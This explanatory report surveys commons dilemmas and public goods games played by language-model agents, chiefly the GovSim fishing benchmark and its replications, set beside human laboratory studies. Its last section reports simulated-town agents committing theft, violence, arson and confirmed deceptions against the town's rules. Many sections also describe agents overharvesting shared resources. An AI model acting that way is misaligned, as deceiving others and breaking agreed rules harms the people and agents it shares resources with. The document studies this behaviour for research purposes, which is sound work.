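# Commons dilemmas and market competition among language-model agents: when restraint breaks down and why

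## What is a commons dilemma, and how is one set up for language-model agents?

In a commons dilemma, several parties draw on a shared resource, and each does better by taking more, but all do worse if everyone does. Fisheries, grazing land and groundwater are the usual examples. Researchers now recreate this dilemma with AI systems by giving several copies of a language model a simulated lake or pasture to share, letting them harvest month after month, and observing whether the stock lasts.

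*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) follows the older literature on multi-agent systems in defining an agent as a decision process that receives observations, chooses actions under a standing objective, and changes the situation it faces next through those actions. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions. Software gives the model a description of the situation and a record of what has happened so far, the model replies in text, and the software turns the reply into an action.

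Language-model agents may come to share real resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, working for different people, that use an online service that can handle only so many requests. An assistant serves its own user well by sending as many requests as it can, but if enough assistants do this, the service slows down for everybody. Something close to this has already happened. According to the paper, automated crawlers competing to download training data took down some small code-hosting sites.

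### The resource, and the argument about it

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on. It shrinks with each withdrawal and may regrow. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, emphasize that keeping people out is costly and that whatever one user takes is unavailable to others. Public radio has only the first feature, because an extra listener takes nothing from the others. Economists call such goods public goods. Common-pool resources and public goods both invite free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions or restraint without contributing or holding back.

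The economic theory of commons dilemmas began with fisheries. In the model that H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer developed in the 1950s, the catch rises with fishing effort up to a maximum sustainable yield and then falls, because a smaller stock replaces itself more slowly. Where nobody controls access, each fisher considers the cost of his own effort but ignores the cost he imposes on the others. The fleet therefore ends up putting in more effort than would produce either the largest sustainable catch or the largest profit. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning that fishers have no surplus left after covering their costs.

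*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) made the idea famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, −1, because all the herdsmen share it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. Hardin's remedies were private property where fences will work and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" elsewhere.

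The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, along with many anthropologists and field researchers, replied that Hardin had described open access, a resource with no rules about entry or use, and that real commons often have such rules. According to Dietz and colleagues, case studies found village and fishing communities that had limited their own use, some for centuries, and the field came to treat Hardin's outcome as a special case. The dispute matters for AI agents because it concerns what the tragedy depends on. Hardin's herdsmen do not talk, make rules or expect future dealings that would affect their choices, and an experimenter can allow or prevent each of these.

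### Two small games

Game theorists treat the commons as a type of social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by taking more or giving less, but all lose if everyone does so. Defection is the choice that favours the individual at the group's expense, and cooperation is the opposite.

The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Each of n players has one unit and either contributes it to a pot or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pot by k and divides it equally among all n players, including those who contributed nothing. In the notation of Willis and colleagues, if n_c players contribute, each contributor receives n_c·k/n, and each defector, who keeps the unit, ends up with n_c·k/n + 1.

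With four players and k = 2, each player ends with 2 if everyone contributes. A player who keeps the unit while the other three contribute gets 3·2/4 + 1 = 2.5. If nobody contributes, each has 1, and a lone contributor has 0.5. Whatever the others do, a player ends with half a unit more by keeping the unit, because a contributor gets back only k/n of it. The dilemma exists for any k between 1 and n, and with k fixed, the incentive to keep the unit grows with the size of the group. In a group of 256, the largest size Willis and colleagues test, a contributor gets back less than a hundredth of the unit.

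Two benchmarks recur throughout the research. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In a single round of the public goods game, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect, which gives a total payoff of 4. The group optimum is the outcome with the highest total payoff. Here, that means everyone contributes, for a total of 8.

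In the collective-risk game, by contrast, a disaster strikes unless at least m players contribute. If enough do, everyone receives a benefit k. Defectors again keep their unit, so a defector gets k + 1 and a contributor gets k. With four players, m = 2 and k = 2, the total payoff is highest when exactly two contribute, which gives them 2 each and the others 3 each. Neither contributor gains by withdrawing, since that would bring on the disaster and leave her with 1. But if nobody contributes, nobody gains by starting, because a lone contributor ends with nothing. So there are good stable outcomes and a bad one, and the players' difficulty is to settle which two of them will contribute. The total is lowest, at 3, when only one player contributes.

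The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a closely related game in which a voter stays at home. Her vote would not be enough if few of her comrades voted, and would not be needed if many did.

### Why repetition can make restraint pay

So far the players have met only once. If they play repeatedly, a player who defects in one round may lose the others' cooperation in later rounds. How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. Commenting on a 1950 experiment in which two people played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, John Nash pointed out that a game with no fixed end can be treated either as one in which players discount later payoffs or as one with a fixed chance of stopping after each round. These two treatments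 are mathematically equivalent.

Suppose the four players in the public goods game all contribute until someone defects, and then never contribute again, a strategy called GRIM. Contributing forever is worth 2 per round, while defecting is worth 2.5 once and 1 per round after that. If δ is the discount factor, contributing is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A purely self-interested player should therefore contribute if they give next round's payoff more than a third of the weight of this round's. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

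Repetition doesn't sustain cooperation when players know which round is last, at least if they reason it through. Nobody has a future to protect in the last round, so everyone defects in it. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so everyone defects then too, and so on back to the first round. Even without a known last round, repetition adds a good stable outcome but doesn't remove the bad one. If everyone else defects in every round, defecting in every round is still the best reply.

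### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, a test that most later work on language models and commons has to take into account. Five agents, all running on the same model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, from 0 to 100 tons, and the simulation carries out the five choices at once. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody catches anything again. A run lasts at most twelve months.

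When the agents request more fish than the lake contains, the simulation hands them out at random, one unit at a time, until they run out. Between harvest and regrowth, the agents talk. A moderator in the role of mayor reads out what each one caught, and the agents can then argue, plead, propose limits or change the subject. Their agreements are not binding. Afterwards, each agent writes down what to remember for planning.

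Piatti and colleagues tell every agent the rules and give it one goal, to make as much income as it can in the long run, "over many months", with each ton caught earning $1,000. They do not tell it that the run stops after twelve months. This is sensible because the backwards reasoning requires a known last month. They also include a worked example of how the lake regrows (90 tons in the lake, 30 caught, 60 left, regrowth to 100), but the agent has to work out for itself how much the group can safely take.

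That amount is the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that leaves the stock no smaller at the start of the next round. Because the stock doubles, the threshold is half the current stock. With 100 tons in the lake, it is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, and with 60 tons, it is 30, or 6 per agent.

Two other settings use the same arithmetic. In the pasture setting, five shepherds decide how many flocks to send out, and each flock eats one hectare of a common that supports 100 flocks. In the pollution setting, five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes one per cent of a river. The grass and the clean water double at the end of each month, as the fish do.

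Piatti and colleagues run each combination of model and setting five times. Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above the collapse level, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months. Gain is the total an agent collects over the run, and efficiency compares the group's total with 600 tons, or 50 tons a month for twelve months. Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainability threshold. Survival and gain are safer to rely on than over-usage, because Piatti and colleagues use one symbol for both the group's 50 tons and a single agent's share of 10, and the over-usage percentage depends heavily on which one is used as the threshold.

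### A year at the lake

Some arithmetic shows how little room there is for error.

| Monthly harvest | When the stock runs out | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons each | It lasts all twelve months | 120 |
| 11 tons each | Month four | 39 |
| 20 tons each | Month one | 20 |
| Four take 10, one takes 60 | Month one | 10 for each of the four, 60 for the one |

If each agent takes 10 tons, the group takes 50, the other 50 double, and the lake is full again. If each takes 20, the lake is empty before the agents have had a chance to talk, and efficiency is 100 out of 600, or about 17 per cent. Even a small excess depletes the lake within a few months. At 11 tons each, the lake goes from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, which leaves only 6 tons for each agent in the fourth month. An agent that looks only one month ahead would miss this decline, because the lake is still 90 per cent full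 at that point.

Suppose that four agents hold at 10 and the fifth considers taking everything it can. Asking for 100 would bring it about 60, since the random allocation will almost always fill the four small requests, but the lake would then be dead. If it held back, it would keep getting 10 a month. The two choices therefore tie at 60 when six months remain, counting the current one, and grabbing yields more only when fewer than six remain. With no fixed end and a discount factor of δ, restraint is worth 10/(1 − δ), which exceeds 60 whenever δ is above 5/6. An agent that knew the run stopped at twelve months could do better than either choice by taking 10 for eleven months and then 60 in the last, for a total of 170, but the other four could work out the same plan.

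So at the start of a long run, a patient agent that cares only about its own income should limit its catch, provided the others limit theirs. If the other four ask for 25 tons each, the lake collapses whatever the fifth agent does, and asking for less only reduces that agent's last catch. It is therefore stable for every agent to take as much as it can, just as it is stable for everyone to defect in the repeated public goods game.

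### Four explanations for an empty lake

Most of the groups that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted their resource. The arithmetic above doesn't by itself support attributing this to selfishness, as in Hardin's tragedy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues make the same point with a shared energy reserve. They calculate what a planner would do for the whole group and what users would do if each cared only about its own service. At a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner and the users would preserve the reserve. The self-interested users run it down only when they give later service less weight. If agents empty a stock that even selfish users would have preserved, we need an explanation other than selfishness, and there are four main candidates.

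Overuse may be a response to incentives, in that taking more serves the agent's assigned objective under the rules of the game. This is the case for an agent that has two months left at the lake, or one that has good reason to expect the others to take too much soon. If incentives are the cause, changing only the payoffs or the length of the game should change the behaviour.

An agent may overharvest because it doesn't work out what its choice, and similar choices by others, will do later. This mistake is easy to make with the harvest of 11 tons. If this is the cause, telling agents the consequences of their harvests should help, even with the same payoffs.

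A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome that occurs because agents did not settle who does what, even though they would all have preferred an available alternative. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any avoidable harm from independent choices, but that definition would also cover most foresight failures and make the causes harder to distinguish. In the narrower sense, the agents may understand the lake perfectly but lack an agreed catch limit and some confidence that the others will keep to it. Conversation should therefore help them much more than teaching them the arithmetic.

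The last candidate explanation is the wording of the test. A model may behave differently when only the story around the numbers changes, such as whether it mentions fishermen, factory owners or long-run income. GovSim's three settings offer a partial check because they tell different stories with the same payoffs. But the settings also differ in difficulty. An agent has one quantity to follow in the lake setting, while in the pasture setting it has to convert numbers of sheep into amounts of grass.

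None of the four requires goal drift, where an agent moves away from its assigned goal, or scheming, where it covertly pursues another. The four can also occur together. For example, an agent that misjudges how fast fish breed may take 15 tons in good faith. When its neighbours hear that figure at the meeting, they may conclude that restraint is over and take what they can before the fish run out.

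## How do people behave in the same games?

People also overuse shared resources in laboratory experiments, sometimes more than selfishness would explain. They do much better once they can talk, even if no one enforces their agreements.

### Eight people and two markets

The best-known experiments come from Indiana University, where Ostrom worked with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), describes the design. Each of eight participants gets a fixed number of tokens every round and divides them between two markets. Market 1 pays a fixed return. Market 2 is the common-pool resource, where each token earns less as the group puts more in. Participants learn the group's total after each round, but not who put in what. The instructions do not mention fish or forests, and they come with tables for estimating earnings.

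A token earned 5 cents in Market 1 and 23 − 0.25X cents in Market 2, where X was the group's total number of tokens in Market 2. The group earned most when X was 36. But a player who added a token bore only part of the resulting fall in the return, so the Nash equilibrium was higher, at 8 tokens each, or 64 in total. At that point, Market 2 produced about 40 per cent of its maximum surplus over Market 1. At 72 tokens, one more per player, the surplus was zero.

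Players who received 10 tokens a round earned 37 per cent of the maximum surplus, which is close to the equilibrium. Players who received 25 tokens earned −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better by ignoring the resource. The equilibrium is the same in both versions, so a purely selfish player who had worked out the game would have behaved the same way in both.

Few individuals put in 8 tokens. People tended to add more until the return dropped sharply, then cut back, then start again once it recovered. In 1997, Deadman programmed simple artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and they reproduced both the cycles and the gap between the 10-token and 25-token groups. This doesn't prove that people used the same rules, but it means trial and error would be enough to produce the overuse.

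### Talk and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let players talk, fine each other, or both. In one version, players completed ten rounds without talking, then met face to face before each later round. After each meeting they chose privately at their terminals, and nobody enforced their agreements. In standard game theory, such promises should change nothing, because each player still gains by breaking them. The table gives the average surplus in this series of experiments, as a share of the maximum.

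| What players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Choose in silence | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | Close to 100% | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | Not tested | 39% before costs |
| Talk once, then fine one another | Not tested | 85% before costs, 69% after |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | Not tested | 93% before costs, 90% after |

Most people kept their promises. In the 10-token games, participants put in more than they had agreed on 19 of 368 occasions, or 5 per cent, and in the 25-token games the rate was 13 per cent. When the total showed that somebody had cheated, the group scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting, and the scolding was often enough to make that person keep to the agreement again.

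Fines achieved little when players couldn't talk. Players had to pay a fee to fine somebody, and the fees and fines used up the gains. Most fines fell on people who had overused the resource, but some players who were fined took revenge on light users, whom they suspected of fining them. Groups that wrote their own rules did impressively well, but they had selected themselves. Four of six groups agreed on a system of fines, and the two that didn't may have been less cooperative to begin with. Those two averaged 56 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time.

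People who depend on real commons behave in broadly the same way as students, according to experiments Ostrom describes with more than 200 users of local forests in rural Colombia. In a related experiment, villagers in five communities could talk to each other, while those in five others faced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the official limit took more from the forest than those who talked. Ostrom and her colleagues also reviewed field studies of fisheries and irrigation systems, and found no group that used the GRIM strategy of never cooperating again after one defection.

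### A resource that grows back

The two-market game resets every round, whereas a lake emptied in May is still empty in June, so players also have to consider later rounds. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game closer to the lake. Five participants move figures around a grid of 29 by 29 cells for four minutes and press a key to pick up tokens worth 2 cents each. How fast new tokens appear depends on how many are left on the grid. If everyone takes as many as they can, the group collects only a few more than the 210 tokens that were there at the start. A group that holds back can expect to collect up to about 665. The best plan is to keep half the cells full for most of the period and then collect all the remaining tokens just before time runs out.

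Janssen and colleagues tested 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played three periods under one set of rules and three under another. Groups that began without talk or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. They emptied it faster in the second and third periods than in the first, even though they had already seen it run out. Experience should have slowed them down if they overused the grid only because they failed to foresee the collapse. More likely, each player now expected the others to rush.

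When participants could send each other text messages before a period, they often agreed to wait until a set time before harvesting. Messaging raised a group's harvest by an estimated 92 tokens per period, on a base of roughly 300. Groups that could send messages before the first three periods did not earn significantly less in the next three, when they could not send messages.

Fines had no such benefit. When Janssen and colleagues let players pay one token to take two from somebody else, after three silent periods, earnings fell. The researchers suggest that a player who is fined without an explanation can't tell whether the others object to how much he took, where he took it or how fast he was moving. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a similar result from another common-pool experiment, in which non-binding agreements improved cooperation but fines did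 not, whether or not players could communicate.

It isn't clear why talk works so well. It may teach people how the resource behaves, help them settle on a plan, change what they expect of each other, or make cheating embarrassing. Janssen wrote in a short note on the study, *Science paper*, that the team was not sure of the precise reason. Talk can fix both failures of foresight and failures of coordination, so it is hard to use it to tell the two apart.

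More recent laboratory studies compare people's harvests from a regrowing stock with what a selfish player would take and what a planner acting for the whole group would take. In their survey of this research, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that people overharvest more often when they are unsure how large the stock is and when participants differ from one another. They also cite a 2025 study by Malézieux and Spiegelman as evidence that harvests do not necessarily rise or fall steadily as a resource gets scarcer. An experiment with only one level of scarcity is therefore weak evidence of how people behave at other levels.

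### Why contributions decline

In a common version of the public goods game, used by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter in 2008, four people play ten rounds together. Each player gets 20 tokens per round to keep or put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the selfish choice is again to contribute nothing. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens, then contributions fall slowly but don't quite reach zero.

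The usual explanation for falling contributions is conditional cooperation, meaning that many people contribute if others do. Suppose each player gives 90 per cent of the group's average contribution in the previous round. An average of 10 tokens in the first round then falls to just under 4 by the tenth, even though nobody's attitude has changed. A few outright free-riders speed up the decline because the others contribute less in response. Contributions also tend to drop further in the last round if players know it is the last, but most people don't reason backwards from there to the earlier rounds.

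Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made punishment central to this research. In their 2002 experiment, a player could pay one unit to take three from another. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, so a punisher could not expect to benefit later from the culprit's better behaviour. People punished low contributors anyway, and contributions rose. But Janssen and colleagues point out that in many of these experiments, as in those on common-pool resources, the punishments cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. Longer games and communication between players could turn this loss into a gain.

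Ostrom notes that in public goods games, people start out more generous than the selfish equilibrium and drift down towards it, while in common-pool games they start out doing worse than the equilibrium and slowly improve. The same population can therefore look kind or greedy depending on the game, which is a good reason to compare a model with people only in the same game.

### When the group must reach a target

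In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues had groups of six students play a collective-risk game. Each student had €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group paid in a total of €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they all lost it with a probability they knew in advance. When this probability was 90 per cent, half the groups reached the target and the others only just missed it. When it was 50 or 10 per cent, nearly all the groups failed.

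The incentives explain much of this. If the group meets the target, a student who pays a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 for certain. In a group where nobody pays, a student can expect to keep €4 if the risk is 90 per cent, €20 if it is 50 per cent and €36 if it is 10 per cent. Missing the target is therefore clearly worse than meeting it only when the risk is 90 per cent. The groups that failed at that level seem to have failed to coordinate, since their members had good reason to want the target met and had already paid in most of the money.

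### Putting models in the same games

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in a 2022 study. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 4 and the other earned 0. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Cooperating more with a fixed partner is a sensible response to the incentives of repeated play.

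The models did not follow this pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon's stayed above 87 per cent. Phi and Llama cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence about the models' dispositions than they seem. The prompt told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute, but also told it to choose only to maximize its points. The model had to answer with a single letter, and the cooperative letter was listed first, so a model that favours first options would appear very cooperative. The condition with changing partners also differed from the human one. Gao and Raffo told a model with a memory that its opponent would change, but paired it with a model that had no memory. All five models are also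 far weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares models from the Qwen 2.5 family with 96 people from the Herrmann experiment in a public goods game. Teo tested six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied settings such as how randomly the models chose their words. People's contributions fell over the ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models contributed more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than one with a known end, as theory recommends. But they did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. Teo concludes that the models recognize a type of game and retrieve a suitable level of cooperation, rather than revising their expectations as they play.

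That conclusion may not hold beyond this one older family. Teo himself cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which tested 25 models in 38 games and found that models do switch to defection in the last round of a finite game. The most cooperative model in that benchmark cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative one. Models differ so much that it makes little sense to ask whether language models as a group cooperate more than people.

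### What a fair comparison needs

Neither of these games has a stock that players can exhaust. GovSim can be compared with Janssen's grid, since in both, five players share a common-pool resource that regrows. But a collapse in GovSim is permanent, whereas the grid refills at the start of every period, so Janssen's participants could ruin the resource, talk about it and try again. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get no second chance, so GovSim's survival rate partly measures how well agents play before they have any experience.

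The choice of human condition also matters. GovSim's agents talk every month and hear what each of them caught, so the silent groups that emptied the grid in 90 seconds are too easy a standard for them. Those groups are a much better match for the agents of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which share an energy reserve but cannot communicate or see each other's withdrawals.

Human participants also keep the money they earn, while a model is only told that its catch is worth something. Even with real stakes, a laboratory game may not predict behaviour elsewhere, but researchers can check whether it does. In a study that Ostrom describes, Fehr and Leibbrandt ran a public goods game with people who fish on a lake in Brazil and then measured their nets. Those who had contributed more in the game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. The equivalent check for a model would be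 whether its play predicts how it uses a computing quota that it really shares.

People and models also play with different goals. An experimenter tells people how they will earn money but leaves them free to care about fairness, while many prompts tell a model to maximize its own income or points. When a person shares, we learn something about that person's values, but a model told to maximize may share because it calculated that sharing would earn more or because it failed to follow the instruction. A fairer test would give both the same instructions, including the same name for the game, since a name alone can change how people and models play.

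Finally, model groups often consist of copies of one model. Among 96 people, some are inclined to free-ride and others to reciprocate, whereas 96 runs of the same model share one set of trained tendencies and vary only through some randomness in the choice of words. Teo could reproduce part of the human spread by adjusting the models' settings, but not the mixture of strategies that produces it in people. Copies may also find cooperation easier, because differences between participants are one reason human groups overuse a resource. But if one copy misjudges how fast the fish breed, the other four will probably make the same mistake. And when a model cooperates with its copy in every round, as Qwen did, the result doesn't show whether it would have tolerated a defector.

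## How often do groups of language-model agents exhaust a shared resource?

In 2024, most groups of language-model agents exhausted the shared resource, often in the first simulated month. By 2026, even some small models usually preserved it in the standard version of GovSim. Groups still often exhaust the resource when they can't talk or when many agents share it. Nobody appears to have published GovSim results for the strongest current models.

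### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each of the three settings. Five models sustained the resource for all twelve months in at least one run.

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6.6 months |
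| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 3.9 months |

Eight other models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, never made the resource last the year. It lasted 1.8 months or less on average, and most of the small models emptied it in the first month.

The gap between those eight and the top three is too large to be luck, but the order within the top three means little. GPT-4o's eight successes in fifteen runs would fit a true survival rate anywhere from about 30 to 75 per cent, even if all the runs were independent. The models also did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, which the average doesn't show.

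Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of conversation by removing it for the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs. Overuse rose by about 22 per cent. They left the weaker models out of this test, but those groups had usually emptied the lake before their first discussion, so their ordinary runs were already close to a test without communication.

When agents running on the stronger models talked, they mostly agreed on catch limits at or below the sustainable level. GPT-4-turbo's agents often proposed limits lower than necessary. Piatti and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' remarks into categories, and a human checker agreed with it on 72 of 100 remarks. About 54 per cent of remarks were negotiation, 45 per cent were exchanges of information, and only 1 per cent were excuses or punishment. Ostrom's human players scolded cheats and often got them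 to comply again, whereas an agent that had overfished usually avoided the subject. However, these remarks came from the better-behaved models, whose agents had less overfishing to criticise.

### Replications and newer models

Three teams have since rerun the experiment. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, used only the lake scenario and ran it three times for each of the original models they tested. Each of these models passed or failed as it had in 2024. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year and caught almost the maximum, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models failed. GPT-4o-mini's agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month.

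GPT-4o survived the full year in all three lake runs. If it also survived every lake run in 2024, it must have survived only three of its ten pasture and pollution runs. Its 2024 survival rate of 53.3 per cent may therefore be the average of one easy setting and two hard ones.

van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also found that larger models did better, but models trained to reason, such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, then found small open models that could sustain the resource, most notably DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. That model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama-3-70B, which failed every run in 2024. So the original finding that only the largest models succeed was true of the models of its time, but size alone was not the cause.

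*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports the most recent results for the standard game. It covers four of the cheaper or older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with five runs each.

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve rounds | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5 of 5 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 70.0% |
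| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 75.5% |

These groups did much better than those of 2024, but the same paper includes modified games in which agents must secure their own survival and can change their rules. In two sets of these runs, every group of GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano collapsed, after 5.8 to 8 rounds on average.

In a related test in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents survived twelve rounds in all five of their runs. That game seems easier than GovSim. Its highest possible payoff comes from extracting nothing, and GPT-4o-mini survived it but emptied the lake in a month in Curvo and colleagues' GovSim runs.

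The trend suggests that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would pass the standard GovSim game, but there appear to be no published GovSim results for them as of early December 2026.

### What a perfect score can show

Five successes out of five are not conclusive, because a group with only a 55 per cent chance of surviving each run would achieve that about one time in twenty. With three runs, a group that fails half the time survives all three one time in eight.

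The runs may also be less independent than they look. Piatti and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model always picks the most likely next word. This makes results easier to reproduce, but repeated runs can be nearly identical. GPT-5.4 Mini's five standard runs in 2026 did not differ on any of the reported measures, so they provide little more evidence than one run would. Testing only a model's most likely behaviour also reveals little about its rare mistakes, which matter because a single bad month can wipe out the lake's fish.

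A group can also survive without making good use of the resource. In Curvo and colleagues' study, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted the year but caught only 59 per cent of what the lake could have yielded. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the GovSim measures into one score and gives three quarters of the weight to survival time, survival rate and over-usage, so a group that hardly fished would score very well.

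Nearly all of these groups consist of copies of one model, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Curvo and colleagues tested mixed groups at the lake. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo or entirely of DeepSeek-V3 performed almost identically, with near-perfect catches and no collapses. When the researchers replaced one of the five agents with GPT-4o-mini, the DeepSeek-V3 groups still lasted twelve months every time, but the GPT-4-turbo groups collapsed after 3.7 months on average.

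In the groups that survived, GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month and cut its catch after the others objected, while the DeepSeek-V3 agents took less than their share when the stock needed to recover. One run in three lasted the year with two GPT-4o-mini agents, and none did with three. A model's score in a group of its own copies therefore doesn't measure how well it can repair damage done by others, as it would need to when sharing a resource with other companies' agents.

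### No discussion, and more agents

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test without discussion, playing 50 games in each setting with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, at a temperature of 0.7. With an ordinary prompt that asked agents to reason before acting, groups of five survived an average of 5.6 of the twelve rounds at the lake, 2.6 on the pasture and 1.4 at the river.

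A recent model can therefore still fail badly. The test doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the lack of discussion, because Yuan and colleagues did not run the same model with discussion. Agents can still succeed without exchanging messages, however. When Yuan and colleagues prompted each silent agent to work out a fair division from the shared situation and its own label, A0 to A4, average survival rose to 11.9 rounds at the lake, 8.6 on the pasture and 10.1 at the river.

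Asking agents to predict each other's behavior was less reliable. One such prompt, ProAgent, cut survival to 3.5 rounds at the lake and to one round at the river. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first. Agents can therefore reach the bad stable outcome of the commons game by reasoning correctly from a pessimistic forecast.

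The researchers then increased the group from 5 agents to as many as 100 without enlarging the resource. Each agent's sustainable share of a full lake falls from 10 tons with 5 agents to 1 ton with 50. With the ordinary prompt and the other existing methods they tried, groups had almost completely collapsed once they reached 50 agents. With the new prompt, lake and pasture groups did as well with 20 agents as with 5, and with 50 they still lasted more than half the game.

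Part of the reason is that many agents worked out how much a single harvester could take, which is half the stock, and mistakenly asked for that much regardless of how many others there were. In the first round on the pasture with 100 agents, more than a fifth of the agents under four of the methods asked for at least half the grass. Two such requests would strip it. Groups of this size also face a coordination problem. Harvests are whole numbers, so 100 agents can sustain a resource of 100 units only if half take one unit and half take nothing.

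Yuan and colleagues also extended the game to 120 rounds and found failures that a twelve-month test mostly misses. With the new prompt, the agents at the river usually harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount. Then, in a single round, they divided the whole stock among themselves instead of the sustainable half. Half the runs had ended this way by round 28. If the chance of this error were the same in every round, it would be about 2.4 per cent, so roughly three quarters of groups would pass a twelve-month test but only about one in twenty would survive all 120 rounds.

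In the lake game, the same agents kept the stock full until the last few rounds and then used it up. This was sensible because they knew when the game would end.

### A town where agents could die

The company Emergence AI built a virtual town with more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools, a much more open-ended simulation than GovSim. It attracted press coverage in 2026, including Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of the town, each with ten agents and lasting fifteen days. Four ran on a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models.

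The agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. They could earn, give away or steal "compute credits", and they could pass laws at the town hall with 70 per cent of the vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents punch each other, steal and burn buildings. The table combines the survivor counts and confirmed deceptions from Akkil and colleagues with the crime counts that IFLScience quotes from the team.

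| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents lasted no more than a week, according to Gizmodo, because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. They hadn't overused anything, so a count of survivors in this town doesn't measure restraint the way GovSim's survival rate is meant to.

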